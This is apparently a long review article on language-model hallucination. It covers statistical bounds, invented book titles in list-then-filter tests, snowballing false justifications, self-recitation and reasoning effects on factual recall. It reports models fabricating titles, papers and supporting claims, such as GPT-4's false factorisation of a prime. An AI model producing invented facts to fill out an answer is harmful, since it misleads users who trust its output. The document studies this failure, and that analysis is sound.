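A model that runs out of known titles could end the list and do little harm, but it tends to produce something plausible instead. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers a statistical reason for this. The argument concerns pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text.

Some facts follow a pattern that a model can learn, as spelling largely does, but others, such as a person's birthday, are arbitrary. Pretraining text contains many birthdays, so the model learns very well what a birthday looks like. It learns a particular person's birthday only if the text states it, usually more than once. For someone almost absent from the training text, the model assigns about the same probability to many dates, and all but one of them are wrong.

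The proof compares writing an answer with judging one. Any language model can act as a judge if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, this judge will make many mistakes. The researchers show that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging.

For arbitrary facts, they turn this into a bound that depends on how many facts are rare. Let N be the number of training examples, and let sr, the singleton rate, be the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in them, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate then satisfies

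err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If N is 100 million, the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is about 18%. The bound uses the singleton rate because, as Alan Turing realised, the share of observations seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version, without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

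Titles are like birthdays in this respect, but have far more plausible wrong answers. In one of OpenAI's examples, researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, and all three gave the wrong year. Every title was in the right field and would have looked plausible in a list of Kalai's publications.

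The theorem doesn't apply directly to book lists, because it assumes that each question has one correct answer apart from "I don't know". It also doesn't make invention inevitable, since a model that answered from a fixed database and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would make no such errors. In a list, the equivalent of "I don't know" is to write no further titles, and the *KITAB* prompt doesn't mention that option. Later training could in principle teach a model to stop, but tests that reward guessing work against this. A model's internal activations may already contain the information needed to stop, since earlier research that OpenAI reviews found signs of a statement's accuracy in them.

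### Titles that fit the condition

The other possible cause is the condition, which the model has already read when it writes the first list. Abdin and colleagues observed that models sometimes list irrelevant books that fit the condition, and gave two of GPT-4's lists as examples.

One query asks for books by Russell Humke Fitzgibbon, a political scientist who wrote about Latin America, with titles that start with v. The catalogue has nine of his books, and only *Visual Outline of Latin American History* meets the condition. GPT-4 listed six titles, none of them by Fitzgibbon. The first two, *The Vatican and the Kremlin* and *The Vatican in World Politics*, meet the condition because the scoring program ignores an opening "The". The other four concern the Catholic Church and the regimes of Austria, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and don't start with v. Abdin and colleagues conclude that the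 model first met the condition with irrelevant books and then listed more on the same theme.

That reading is plausible, but the demand for more titles explains the list equally well. GPT-4 named none of the nine real books, so it may have had no information about them and had to fill the list with other titles. The two Vatican titles are also real books, by Camille Cianfarra and Avro Manhattan. If the condition influenced GPT-4 here, it led the model to list other people's books before inventing any.

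The other list is for Johnston McCulley, who created Zorro, and the condition was that the title contain a person's name. GPT-4 began with three titles that McCulley did write, including *The Mark of Zorro* and ending with *The Crimson Clown*. It then listed one Crimson Clown sequel after another, moving towards the end of the alphabet with the clown's "triumph", "victory", "willingness" and "zeal", until the words themselves became nonsense. This looks like a repetition loop, in which each title makes another of the same form more probable. The condition hardly explains it, because the sequels don't contain an ordinary person's name. Abdin and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, so no random choice could break the loop, and the limit of 3,000 tokens let it continue for a long time.

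The catalogue lacks *The Crimson Clown*, so even the real book counts as irrelevant, along with every sequel. If the catalogue had included it, the program would have accepted the book and all the sequels as one correct title.

The researchers chose these two lists because they show a problem, so we can't infer from them how common it is. The averages are a better test, as the Tamsin example shows.

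| Stage | Real titles | Invented titles | Invented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 5 | 7 | 58% |
| Final answer, if three inventions fit by chance | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| Final answer, if the model wrote six inventions to fit | 2 | 6 | 75% |

If the model invents titles to fit the condition, they should pass the filter more easily than real books, so filtering should raise the invented share. If the condition doesn't influence the inventions, the share should stay about the same. In *KITAB*, the average irrelevant share fell for both models. This suggests that titles invented to fit the condition weren't the main problem across all queries, although the models may also have dropped some titles they were unsure of, which would hide the effect.

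Titles that contain a city's name may be an exception. After filtering, 46% of GPT-4's titles for this condition were irrelevant. The average for its first lists was 42%, and none of the other seven conditions ended above that. GPT-3.5's final share was also highest for city names, at 52%, compared with an average of 47% for its first lists. A title with a city in it is easy to invent, and few authors have many real ones. But Abdin and colleagues don't break down the first lists by condition, so the city lists may have been worse than average from the start.

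Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. The journal requirement is hard to meet because much of the field's best-known work is published at conferences. With little or no reasoning, 75% of GPT-5.2's suggestions and 66% of Gemini's were real papers that hadn't appeared in a journal. With reasoning, these shares fell to 13% and 26%.

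Some of the apparent improvement came from false details. The share of real papers that the models wrongly presented as journal articles rose from 4.8% to 10.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 6.8% to 12.8% for Gemini. The share of invented papers also rose, from 6% to 12% for Gemini and from 8% to 10.8% for GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2's rise could be due to chance. Of the 57 papers invented by the reasoning versions, 25 were survey articles, which are easy to believe because one could exist on almost any topic.

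This supports the idea that models alter or invent items to meet a condition, but it doesn't isolate the condition as the cause, because Niimi ran no version without the journal rule. The prompt also required exactly ten papers with every field filled in and gave no option to answer "I don't know", which pushed the models to answer beyond what they knew. *KITAB* would also score most of these errors differently. If a model misdates a real book to make it fit, its program checks the catalogue's date and records a broken condition, not an irrelevant title.

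### The missing control

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to withhold the condition until the model has finished its first list, then have it filter that list in a second call. Lists written with the condition in the prompt should also go through a second call, so that the two versions differ only in whether the model had the condition when it wrote the list.

If the model lists irrelevant titles because it was asked for a full list, hiding the condition should make little difference to their share. If the condition causes them, their share should fall, mostly because irrelevant titles that fit the condition disappear. Researchers could measure the condition's influence without checking who wrote each work, by counting whether, for example, titles with a city in them are more common when the model has seen a condition about cities.

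The unconstrained request in *KITAB* comes close to the first half of this experiment. But Abdin and colleagues didn't pass those lists on for filtering, or compare their share of irrelevant items with the 42% and 47% found when the model was given the condition. The two causes can also act together. A model that has run out of known titles has to write something, and the condition may then influence what it writes.

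### Why filtering keeps wrong titles

At the second step, the prompt instructs the model to select the books that satisfy the condition, but it includes no instruction to check again that the author wrote them. A model that followed this prompt perfectly would keep every invented title that fits the condition.

Even if a model did check the list, the list would still be in its context and influence every token that follows. Appearing under "All Books" makes a title far more likely to be chosen under "Final Output". *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes this in terms of learned associations between pieces of text. In its example, a mention of "Lion King" strengthens the association with "Elton John", and a false statement can strengthen the association with a false answer in the same way.

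*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) is a well-known early demonstration that models can build on their own mistakes. The paper tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime, and every number was. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. The third listed 12 flights and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. Justifying a wrong answer therefore required a false claim, such as a factor, a senator or a flight that didn't exist.

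Both models nearly always wrote "Yes" or "No" first and explained afterwards. ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%. The researchers then put each false claim to the same model in a new conversation. Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%. For example, GPT-4 gave 13 × 745 as a factorisation of the prime number 9677, but when asked separately, it answered that 13 is not a factor. This means the models made many of the false claims to support an answer they had already given, not because they lacked the knowledge.

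Adding "Let's think step by step" moved the answer to the end and cut the error rates to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. The remaining errors still tended to snowball. Of GPT-4's 58 wrong answers, 55 contained a false claim that it could recognise as wrong when checking that claim separately. These errors now began with a mistake in an early step instead of a hasty "Yes" or "No".

List-then-filter prompting also puts the answer at the end, which should keep the model from justifying a hasty choice, but the first list can still influence the answer. A model might reject *The Orchard at Lorain* if asked whether Toni Morrison wrote it, yet keep it in the final answer because it appears in the list. Nobody knows how many of the wrong titles in *KITAB* the models would have rejected if asked, because Abdin and colleagues didn't ask about them one at a time.

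The biographies from Zhao and colleagues suggest that one error doesn't usually lead to many others. They marked every statement in each biography as right or wrong and looked for correlations. A wrong statement made the next one slightly more likely to be wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no clear effect on later ones. They also changed a fact in the opening sentence, such as the actor Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let GPT-4o continue from there. The accuracy of the next sentence was 91.5%, compared with 92.0% after the original opening. The accuracy of everything after the opening was 91.2% with the planted error and 90.8% without it.

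This is consistent with the snowballing result, because the two experiments planted or provoked very different errors. A biography that gets a birth date wrong by a year can still be true in every other detail, but a model that has written that 9677 is not prime can't justify that without another falsehood. Lists fall between these cases, because one wrong title doesn't logically require another but can set a pattern, as it did in the lists for Fitzgibbon and McCulley. The more important problem for list-then-filter prompting is that the model copies the wrong title into its answer, which can happen even if the title leads to no further errors.

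### Whether newer models correct themselves

Newer models sometimes notice an error partway through a response. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested this by planting errors in models' reasoning, including on mathematics problems. All the models, which ranged from 7 to 671 billion parameters, recovered at least some of the time, even those whose developers hadn't advertised training for it. Some wrote remarks such as "Wait a minute, let me double-check that". But the planted errors clearly lowered the accuracy of every model except the reasoning model R1.

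A mathematical slip is easier to catch than an invented book, because the model can redo the calculation. *PHRBench* (2026) is more relevant to false facts. It has 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming, each with one true background text and several versions that contain an error. Across 18 models, accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower with the false text than with the true text. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, from 61.6% to 44.7%. Part of these gaps may come from the true text helping, since the false text is compared with true text rather than with no text.

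*PHRBench* also sorts the responses by how the model dealt with the false statement. GPT-5.2 accepted it in 41% of responses, worked around it in 55% and explicitly corrected it in less than 4%. Qwen3-235B corrected it most often, in 39% of responses. These rates partly reflect how much the models wrote. GPT-5.2's responses averaged only 45 tokens, which left little room for corrections, while Qwen3-235B's averaged 415. Within the Qwen2.5 family, correction became more common with size, from 8% in the smallest model to 26% in the largest, but the loss of accuracy also doubled, from 4 points to 8.

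In *PHRBench*, the effect on accuracy depended heavily on the kind of error. Models kept about 98% of their accuracy when given outdated scientific theories, while false statements about the particular case reduced it the most. An invented title in a list of someone's books is probably more like the second kind, since it is a specific claim that general knowledge can't refute. But *PHRBench* put its errors in the prompt, and a model may treat a user's text differently from its own.

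*HalluHard* (2026) found that models often repeated their own false citations in later turns of a conversation, which its authors attribute to the models conditioning on their earlier mistakes. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that later reasoning steps within a single response also drew on earlier false ones. More capable models hallucinated less in *HalluHard*, and GPT-5.2 was a substantial improvement on GPT-5. If that carries over to book lists, newer models will put fewer wrong titles in the first list, leaving fewer for the filter to miss.

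## When recalling related facts first improves the answer

Self-retrieval has a better record on questions with a single answer. In 2022, two groups of researchers had models write a passage about a question before answering it, and accuracy rose on almost every test they reported. Studies from 2026 found a similar effect in reasoning models and examined its causes. Recalled facts help, but in at least one recent model, filler text that contains no facts also helps.

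### Writing a passage before answering

Yu and colleagues call their method generate-then-read. They first prompt the model for a background document from Wikipedia that would answer the question. They then put that document before the question and prompt the model for the answer. They used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. It had no access to Wikipedia, so mentioning Wikipedia in the first prompt could only influence the style and content of what it wrote from memory.

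The formula for this method, p(a | q) = Σ p(a | d, q) · p(d | q), sums over every document d that the model could write, which is infeasible in practice. Yu and colleagues therefore use p(a | d̂, q) instead, where d̂ is a single document that the model writes by always taking the most probable next token. This takes little compute, but it makes the answer more vulnerable to a false claim, because the document containing the claim may be the only one the model reads instead of one among many in the sum.

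The table gives exact-match scores, the percentage of questions where the model's answer matches an accepted one, ignoring details such as capital letters.

| Prompt | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.9 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| Model's own document | 28.0 | 59.0 | 24.6 |
| Document found through Google | 28.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |

On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the model's own document was nearly as useful as one from Google. The scores in the table give an average gain of 4.9 points over direct answers, not the 6.9 that Yu and colleagues report in their text. The gain was smallest on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Sun and colleagues also saw strong models gain little on TriviaQA, and suspect that quiz questions already contain so much context that a recited passage adds less.

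Yu and colleagues' direct prompt ended with "The answer is", so the model had to answer at once. They were therefore comparing some intermediate text with none, which made it easier for self-retrieval to show an improvement than in the book-list experiments, where even the direct prompt asked for reasons.

One weakness of the method is facts that change. About 16.5% of the questions in Natural Questions have answers that depend on the date, and a model can't recall anything that happened after its training data ends. These questions also make the scores less reliable. When asked who won the National League's Most Valuable Player award, the model correctly wrote that Giancarlo Stanton won in 2017 and Christian Yelich in 2018. It then answered Yelich, which counted as wrong because the reference answer was Stanton.

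Some of the generated documents were false. Yu and colleagues checked 100 answers from a variant in which a smaller, specially trained model read ten generated documents. Of the answers, 49 were correct, and 29 involved a dated question or an incomplete reference answer. The other 22 were real errors, and in eight of them the generated text was invented. For example, the larger model wrote that a monster kills Will Byers in the first episode of *Stranger Things*, and the smaller model answered that Byers dies in it. The right answer was Benny Hammond. Generating ten documents gives only limited protection against this, because they tend to repeat the same content.

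### Reciting twenty passages and taking a vote

Sun and colleagues' method, recite-and-answer, uses many passages instead of one. The prompt includes a few example questions, each with a suitable passage. The model then recites 20 passages, chosen partly at random, and answers the question once from each. The final answer is the most common one. This roughly computes the sum over documents, because passages the model is more likely to write appear more often in the sample.

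On Natural Questions, accuracy rose by 2.9 to 4.4 points for the four models tested (PaLM, UL2, OPT and Codex). On TriviaQA, UL2's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 53.4% and OPT's from 45.9% to 49.0%.

Some of this improvement comes from the vote. Sun and colleagues list 20 samples for recite-and-answer but give no such number for the direct baseline, which apparently answered only once. Their error analysis allows a fairer comparison. On TriviaQA, a single recitation led to a correct answer 45.7% of the time for UL2 and 42.6% for OPT. Both figures are about three points below the same model's score for direct answers, so recitation beat direct answering only after the vote.

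This may slightly underrate recitation, because random sampling introduces errors that a model might avoid by always choosing the most probable token. But without a direct-answer baseline that also used 20 votes, we can't tell how much of the gain came from reciting.

HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, offers a better comparison because chain of thought also used 20 samples there. Recitation beat chain of thought by 2.7 points for PaLM, 1.4 for UL2 and 0.9 for OPT.

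When the passage UL2 recited contained the correct answer to a TriviaQA question, the model answered correctly 81% of the time, compared with 21% when the passage didn't contain it. Easy questions would produce some of this difference even if reciting didn't help, since a model that knows the answer will tend to get both the passage and the answer right.

Both groups scored the final answers and didn't systematically count false statements in the passages, so they didn't measure fabrication the way the book-list experiments did. One HotpotQA question is whether the bands Local H and For Against are both from the United States. In four recitations, UL2 placed Local H in San Diego, Los Angeles, Austin and Chicago, and For Against in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Nashville and New York. At most one city can be right for each band, so most of these claims are false, but every recitation supports the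 correct answer, which is yes.

### Turning reasoning on and off

The equivalent experiment with reasoning models is to make them answer with their reasoning left empty. Ma and Hewitt (2026) did this on TriviaQA and Natural Questions in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. Reasoning raised the score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 45.2% to 60.1% on TriviaQA and from 24.6% to 30.7% on Natural Questions. Olmo-3-7B-Think gained 13.7 and 4.9 points. A smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters gained less than a point on each, perhaps because it had little knowledge to recall.

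An empty reasoning section is unusual for a model trained to reason before answering, and this alone might make its answers worse. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by using three hybrid models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which were trained to work with reasoning on or off. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so any difference must come from how it uses its knowledge.

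They asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of the SimpleQA test, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. The EntityQuestions items follow four templates, such as "Who is the author of [X]?" Each model answered every question 100 times in each mode.

The main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the standard estimate is

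pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Suppose that 2 of 100 answers are correct. Then pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is 2%, while pass@10 is 19% and pass@50 is 75%. A high pass@k for a large k means that the model can produce the answer, even if it rarely does.

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both question sets. The gap between scores with and without reasoning often widened as k grew, and some of Qwen3-32B's scores on SimpleQA-Verified nearly doubled. If reasoning had only made likely answers more likely, the gap should have narrowed, since 100 attempts without reasoning would have produced those answers too. So reasoning seems to bring out answers that the model almost never gives otherwise.

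This matters less to a user who gets one answer and couldn't pick the right one out of 100. Pass@k also doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a model could raise its score by guessing more widely.

The gains don't seem to come mainly from breaking hard questions into parts. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified need only one fact, and Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that complex questions benefited more. With so few complex questions, however, they could have missed a moderate difference.

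### Filler text also helps

Gekhman and colleagues then tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. On EntityQuestions it was 55.4%, compared with 45.7%.

As a control, the researchers wrote "Let me think." only once. This helped less than repeating it, so the length of the text must matter, not just whether the model is in reasoning mode. The network computes vectors for every token in the context, including filler, and later tokens can use them. Extra tokens therefore let the model do more computation before it answers, even if none of that computation appears in the text.

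One question was when the food scientist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, Flash answered 2019. With reasoning, it restated the question, planned a web search it couldn't carry out, and correctly answered 2018. It also answered 2018 after the long filler text, but not after a single "Let me think."

With its ordinary reasoning, Flash scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. These scores exclude 25 and 39 questions respectively, so they aren't exactly comparable with the filler scores, but the two sets are close enough to suggest that filler provides most of the gain when the model gives only one answer. Real reasoning did better than filler of any length on a summary measure that gives more weight to large values of k. The content of the reasoning may therefore matter most for answers the model seldom reaches.

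Gekhman and colleagues point out that early studies of chain of thought found no benefit from filler text. If filler text also didn't help the models from 2022, extra computation is unlikely to explain the gains from generate-then-read.

Results from Ma and Hewitt also suggest that reasoning can be useful without looking like retrieval. They trained GPT-OSS-20B further on TriviaQA, rewarding only correct answers. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which it hadn't trained on. Its reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average and didn't consistently look better to the researchers. The trained model often just stated the correct answer earlier.

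### Testing the recalled facts themselves

Gekhman and colleagues call the other part of the effect factual priming. They propose that recalling facts related to a question makes the answer easier to produce, much as thinking of one concept can remind a person of related ones.

To test this, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the factual statements from each piece of reasoning, or trace. They used further prompts to delete statements that only repeated the question or that linked the correct answer to it. They also removed statements that revealed Flash's original answer, in case it differed from the correct one. Flash then answered the question again using the remaining statements.

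In one version, the list went into the prompt and reasoning was off. In the other, the list replaced the model's reasoning. Each version had a control that used meaningless text of similar length instead of the facts. With reasoning off, that text was the sentence "There is no factual information in the context" repeated many times.

One question asked for the name of the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, Flash wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed ten kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The filter then deleted the statement that Birendra was the tenth king but kept the first nine. With reasoning off, Flash again answered Birendra when given these nine kings, but named the seventh king, Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, when given filler of the same length.

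Listing the nine names probably helped by turning a hard question into an easier one. Text about Nepal often mentions that Birendra succeeded Mahendra, the ninth king, but doesn't often number the kings. Since the list ended with Mahendra, the model only had to recall who succeeded him.

On both question sets, fact lists did considerably better than their controls, whether they appeared in the prompt or replaced the reasoning. On EntityQuestions, a list that replaced the reasoning did as well as the full reasoning while using far fewer tokens. When the researchers applied a stricter filter that removed every statement mentioning the correct answer, the effect weakened but didn't disappear.

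These controls are good evidence that the facts themselves helped, beyond any benefit from extra tokens. Some lists may still have hinted at the answer, since they came from traces in which the model was already working towards one. The detailed experiments also covered only Gemini 2.5 Flash, so how much facts and filler each help may differ in other models.

### What false facts do to the answer

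The facts a model recalls may be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues gave Flash access to web search and had it check every extracted fact in 100 traces per question. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct, and left out traces that had no facts or that they couldn't fully check. The final answer was correct much more often after clean traces.

| Question set | Correct after a clean trace | Correct after a trace with a false fact |
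|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Wrong answers could be more common in traces with false facts even if those facts did no harm. A model that knows little about a subject will tend to get both the related facts and the answer wrong, so traces with false facts will come disproportionately from hard questions.

The researchers therefore compared clean and false-fact traces for the same question. They used only questions with at least ten traces of each kind and dropped those that the model always or never answered correctly. For each remaining question, they plotted the share of correct answers after false-fact traces against the share after clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the points would lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

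If the fitted line passes close to zero, a question that the model answers correctly in 50% of clean traces would be answered correctly in about 42% or 43% of traces that contain a false fact. This drop is much smaller than the one in the table, especially for EntityQuestions, where accuracy fell by more than half. Much of the raw gap therefore probably reflects harder questions. Even the smaller drop may be overstated, because some rates come from as few as ten traces, and random error in the clean rates flattens the fitted line.

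Comparing traces for the same question also can't show that the false facts caused the wrong answers. An early mistake, such as confusing two people with the same name, may cause the model to get both the facts and the answer wrong. The model may also arrive at a wrong answer first and then generate false facts that support it.

The number of facts matters too, since a single error stops a trace from being clean. If each fact independently has a 95% chance of being correct, a trace with two facts will be clean 90% of the time, but one with 20 facts only 36% of the time. A model may well write more facts when it is less certain of the answer. If so, the traces with false facts would include more of its least certain attempts.

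The researchers prompted the checker to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no supporting evidence, so it probably marked some true but obscure facts as false. They checked 20 labels by hand and found them all accurate, but that is a small sample.

A direct test would change one true fact in a model's reasoning to a false one and let the model answer again. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* with Chem-R, a chemistry reasoning model. They took 669 questions on translating between molecules and their descriptions that Chem-R had answered correctly, and changed true claims in its reasoning about functional groups, small standard parts of a molecule, to false ones. Only 5.1% of the answers became wrong, compared with 41.3% when they made the same kind of change in the question.

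The reasoning as a whole still mattered, since replacing the entire trace with one from another problem spoiled about 30% of a larger set of answers. Li and colleagues found that Chem-R relied partly on fragments of the molecule's structure it had drafted in its reasoning, and that altering these harmed its answers more than altering the verbal claims did.

This result may not carry over to questions about obscure people or events. A chemistry question describes the molecule, so the model can rely on the description and ignore its own false remark, but a question about when someone received an award contains little that could correct a false recollection. The effect of a planted error on such questions is still unclear, though the chemistry result is a reason not to assume it is large.

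Gekhman and colleagues also simulated a system that kept only the better traces. For each question, they calculated the chance that a randomly drawn trace gave a correct answer when they drew from all traces, from those with facts, and from those whose facts were all correct.

| Traces used | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only those with facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
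| Only those with correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

On SimpleQA-Verified, about two thirds of the gain came from choosing traces that contained any facts. Requiring those facts to be correct added only 1.1 points, which suggests that false facts do less damage than the raw comparison implies. The method checks facts with web search, so it isn't really closed-book, and a system that can look up every intermediate fact could also try looking up the answer.

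### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models answer wrongly because they lack a fact and how often because they fail to recall one they have stored. They wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models.

To test whether a model has stored a fact, such as that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the researchers give the model the text that leads up to the fact in the Wikipedia article. With reasoning off, the model then completes the sentence or answers a question about the fact. The fact counts as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers are correct on either task.

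A fact counts as known only if it passes a harder test, in which the model answers four questions, two in each direction, without any article text. For instance, it has to name the venue where Oasis first played and also the band that first played at the Boardwalk. More than half of its gradable answers to each question must be correct.

By this measure, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them with reasoning off and 11–12% with reasoning on. Among the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of those it didn't seem to have stored. We would expect this if reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it has already stored.

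Reasoning helped most with rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It could directly recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Reasoning added 11.3 points for the popular facts and 20.1 for the rare ones.

The pattern was similar for reversed questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when the question reversed that order. Reasoning closed most of the gap. Models didn't have this trouble when the reversed questions were multiple-choice, which suggests that they had stored the connection but couldn't produce it unaided.

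However, the knowledge test is stricter than the storage test, which exaggerates the gap between stored and known facts. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each task and the results were independent, it would pass at least one of the two storage tasks 99% of the time, but all four knowledge questions only 66% of the time. Real results aren't independent, so this is an extreme case, but some of the apparent failures of recall may reflect the stricter test. The article text may also help a model guess a fact it never learned, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

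Calderon and colleagues also found that, for models trained to reason, reasoning produced a higher share of correct answers to the same question. This eases the worry that reasoning raises pass@k only by making guesses more varied, which should have made the answers less consistent.

The high storage rates apply to the strongest recent models and to facts in Wikipedia. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to store 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter model failed to store 23%. The older models in the book-list experiments may therefore never have learned many of the titles by obscure authors.

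### Cues and candidate items

When a question has one answer, the model can use a related fact as a cue and leave it out of the answer. In list-then-filter prompting, by contrast, every item in the first list is a candidate for the final answer. Cues also don't have to form a complete set, so the model can stop after two or three facts that it can recall reliably.

Suppose someone asks when Toni Morrison's *Sula* came out. The model might first recall that *The Bluest Eye* appeared in 1970 and *Song of Solomon* in 1977, and then answer 1973. If it also recalled an invented book, *The Orchard at Lorain*, from 1976, the answer could still be right, and the invented title wouldn't appear in it. But if someone asks for all of Morrison's books from 1970 to 1980, the invented title fits the dates and will probably end up in the answer.

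False cues can sometimes do harm. In the question about Nepal, misspelling the fourth king's name would probably make no difference, but leaving out one of the first nine kings would move the eleventh into tenth place. The distinction also fails when a model lists possible answers to a single-answer question, which Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning traces often do. The model may choose a wrong candidate, but normally at most one of them becomes the answer.

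Recalling related facts might also help with lists. Before naming any titles, a model could recall when an author was active, which publishers they worked with or whether they wrote a series. The list-then-filter prompt in the book experiments doesn't include this step, and none of these single-answer studies tested whether adding it would make a full list more accurate.

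## Longer reasoning and the decision to answer

What a model writes while reasoning affects both which answer it finds and whether it answers at all. A model that would have written "I don't know" after a few lines may guess after several pages. In the largest study of this, longer reasoning had a much larger effect on how often models answered than on how many answers they got right.

### The two parts of a hallucination rate

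The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly depends on how often it answers and how often those answers are wrong:

hallucination rate = share of questions answered × error rate among those answers.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions about when little-known scientists received their awards. With brief reasoning, it answers 40, 25 correctly and 15 wrongly. With much longer reasoning, it gives the same 40 answers and also attempts 30 of the 60 questions it had declined, getting 3 right and 27 wrong.

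| Reasoning | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 25 | 15 | 60 | 40% | 37.5% |
| Long | 28 | 42 | 30 | 70% | 60% |

Accuracy has risen by three points, so a benchmark that counts only correct answers would show a small improvement. But the hallucination rate has almost tripled, from 15% to 42%. The whole increase comes from questions the model previously left unanswered, where its guesses are wrong nine times out of ten.

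### Fourteen models with more time to reason

Zhao and colleagues tested whether more computation helps reasoning models recall facts, and found something close to this pattern in several of them. The study covers 14 models and three sets of questions, and no model could search the web. They first posted their results in September 2025 and later revised them.

The researchers used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, and all 824 from FRAMES. The FACTS Parametric questions resemble search engine queries ("highest hockey stadium in india"). FRAMES questions often require a model to combine facts, for example to work out which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died.

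The researchers lengthened the reasoning in three ways. For OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini, they raised the reasoning effort setting from low to high. For Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, they increased the number of tokens the model could use for reasoning. For the Qwen3 models and the smaller models that DeepSeek derived from R1, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning. Adding "Wait" may do more than lengthen the reasoning, since it can also prompt a model to reconsider what it has just written.

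The researchers instructed most models to answer only when they were sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". With this instruction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers left it out for those two. GPT-4o mini graded the answers, and its grades differed from human grades in two of 300 cases.

Longer reasoning rarely raised accuracy. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, and its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three tests. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points when its reasoning almost tripled in length. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained three to five points between low and medium effort, but nothing more at high effort.

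The Gemini 2.5 models did gain more than six points of accuracy on SimpleQA as their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. With the smallest budget, they often ran out of tokens before they finished reasoning. Doubling the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain on SimpleQA.

Hallucination rates changed much more. The table gives the larger changes on SimpleQA, in percentage points.

| Model | Change in hallucination rate with longer reasoning |
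|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | more than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 |

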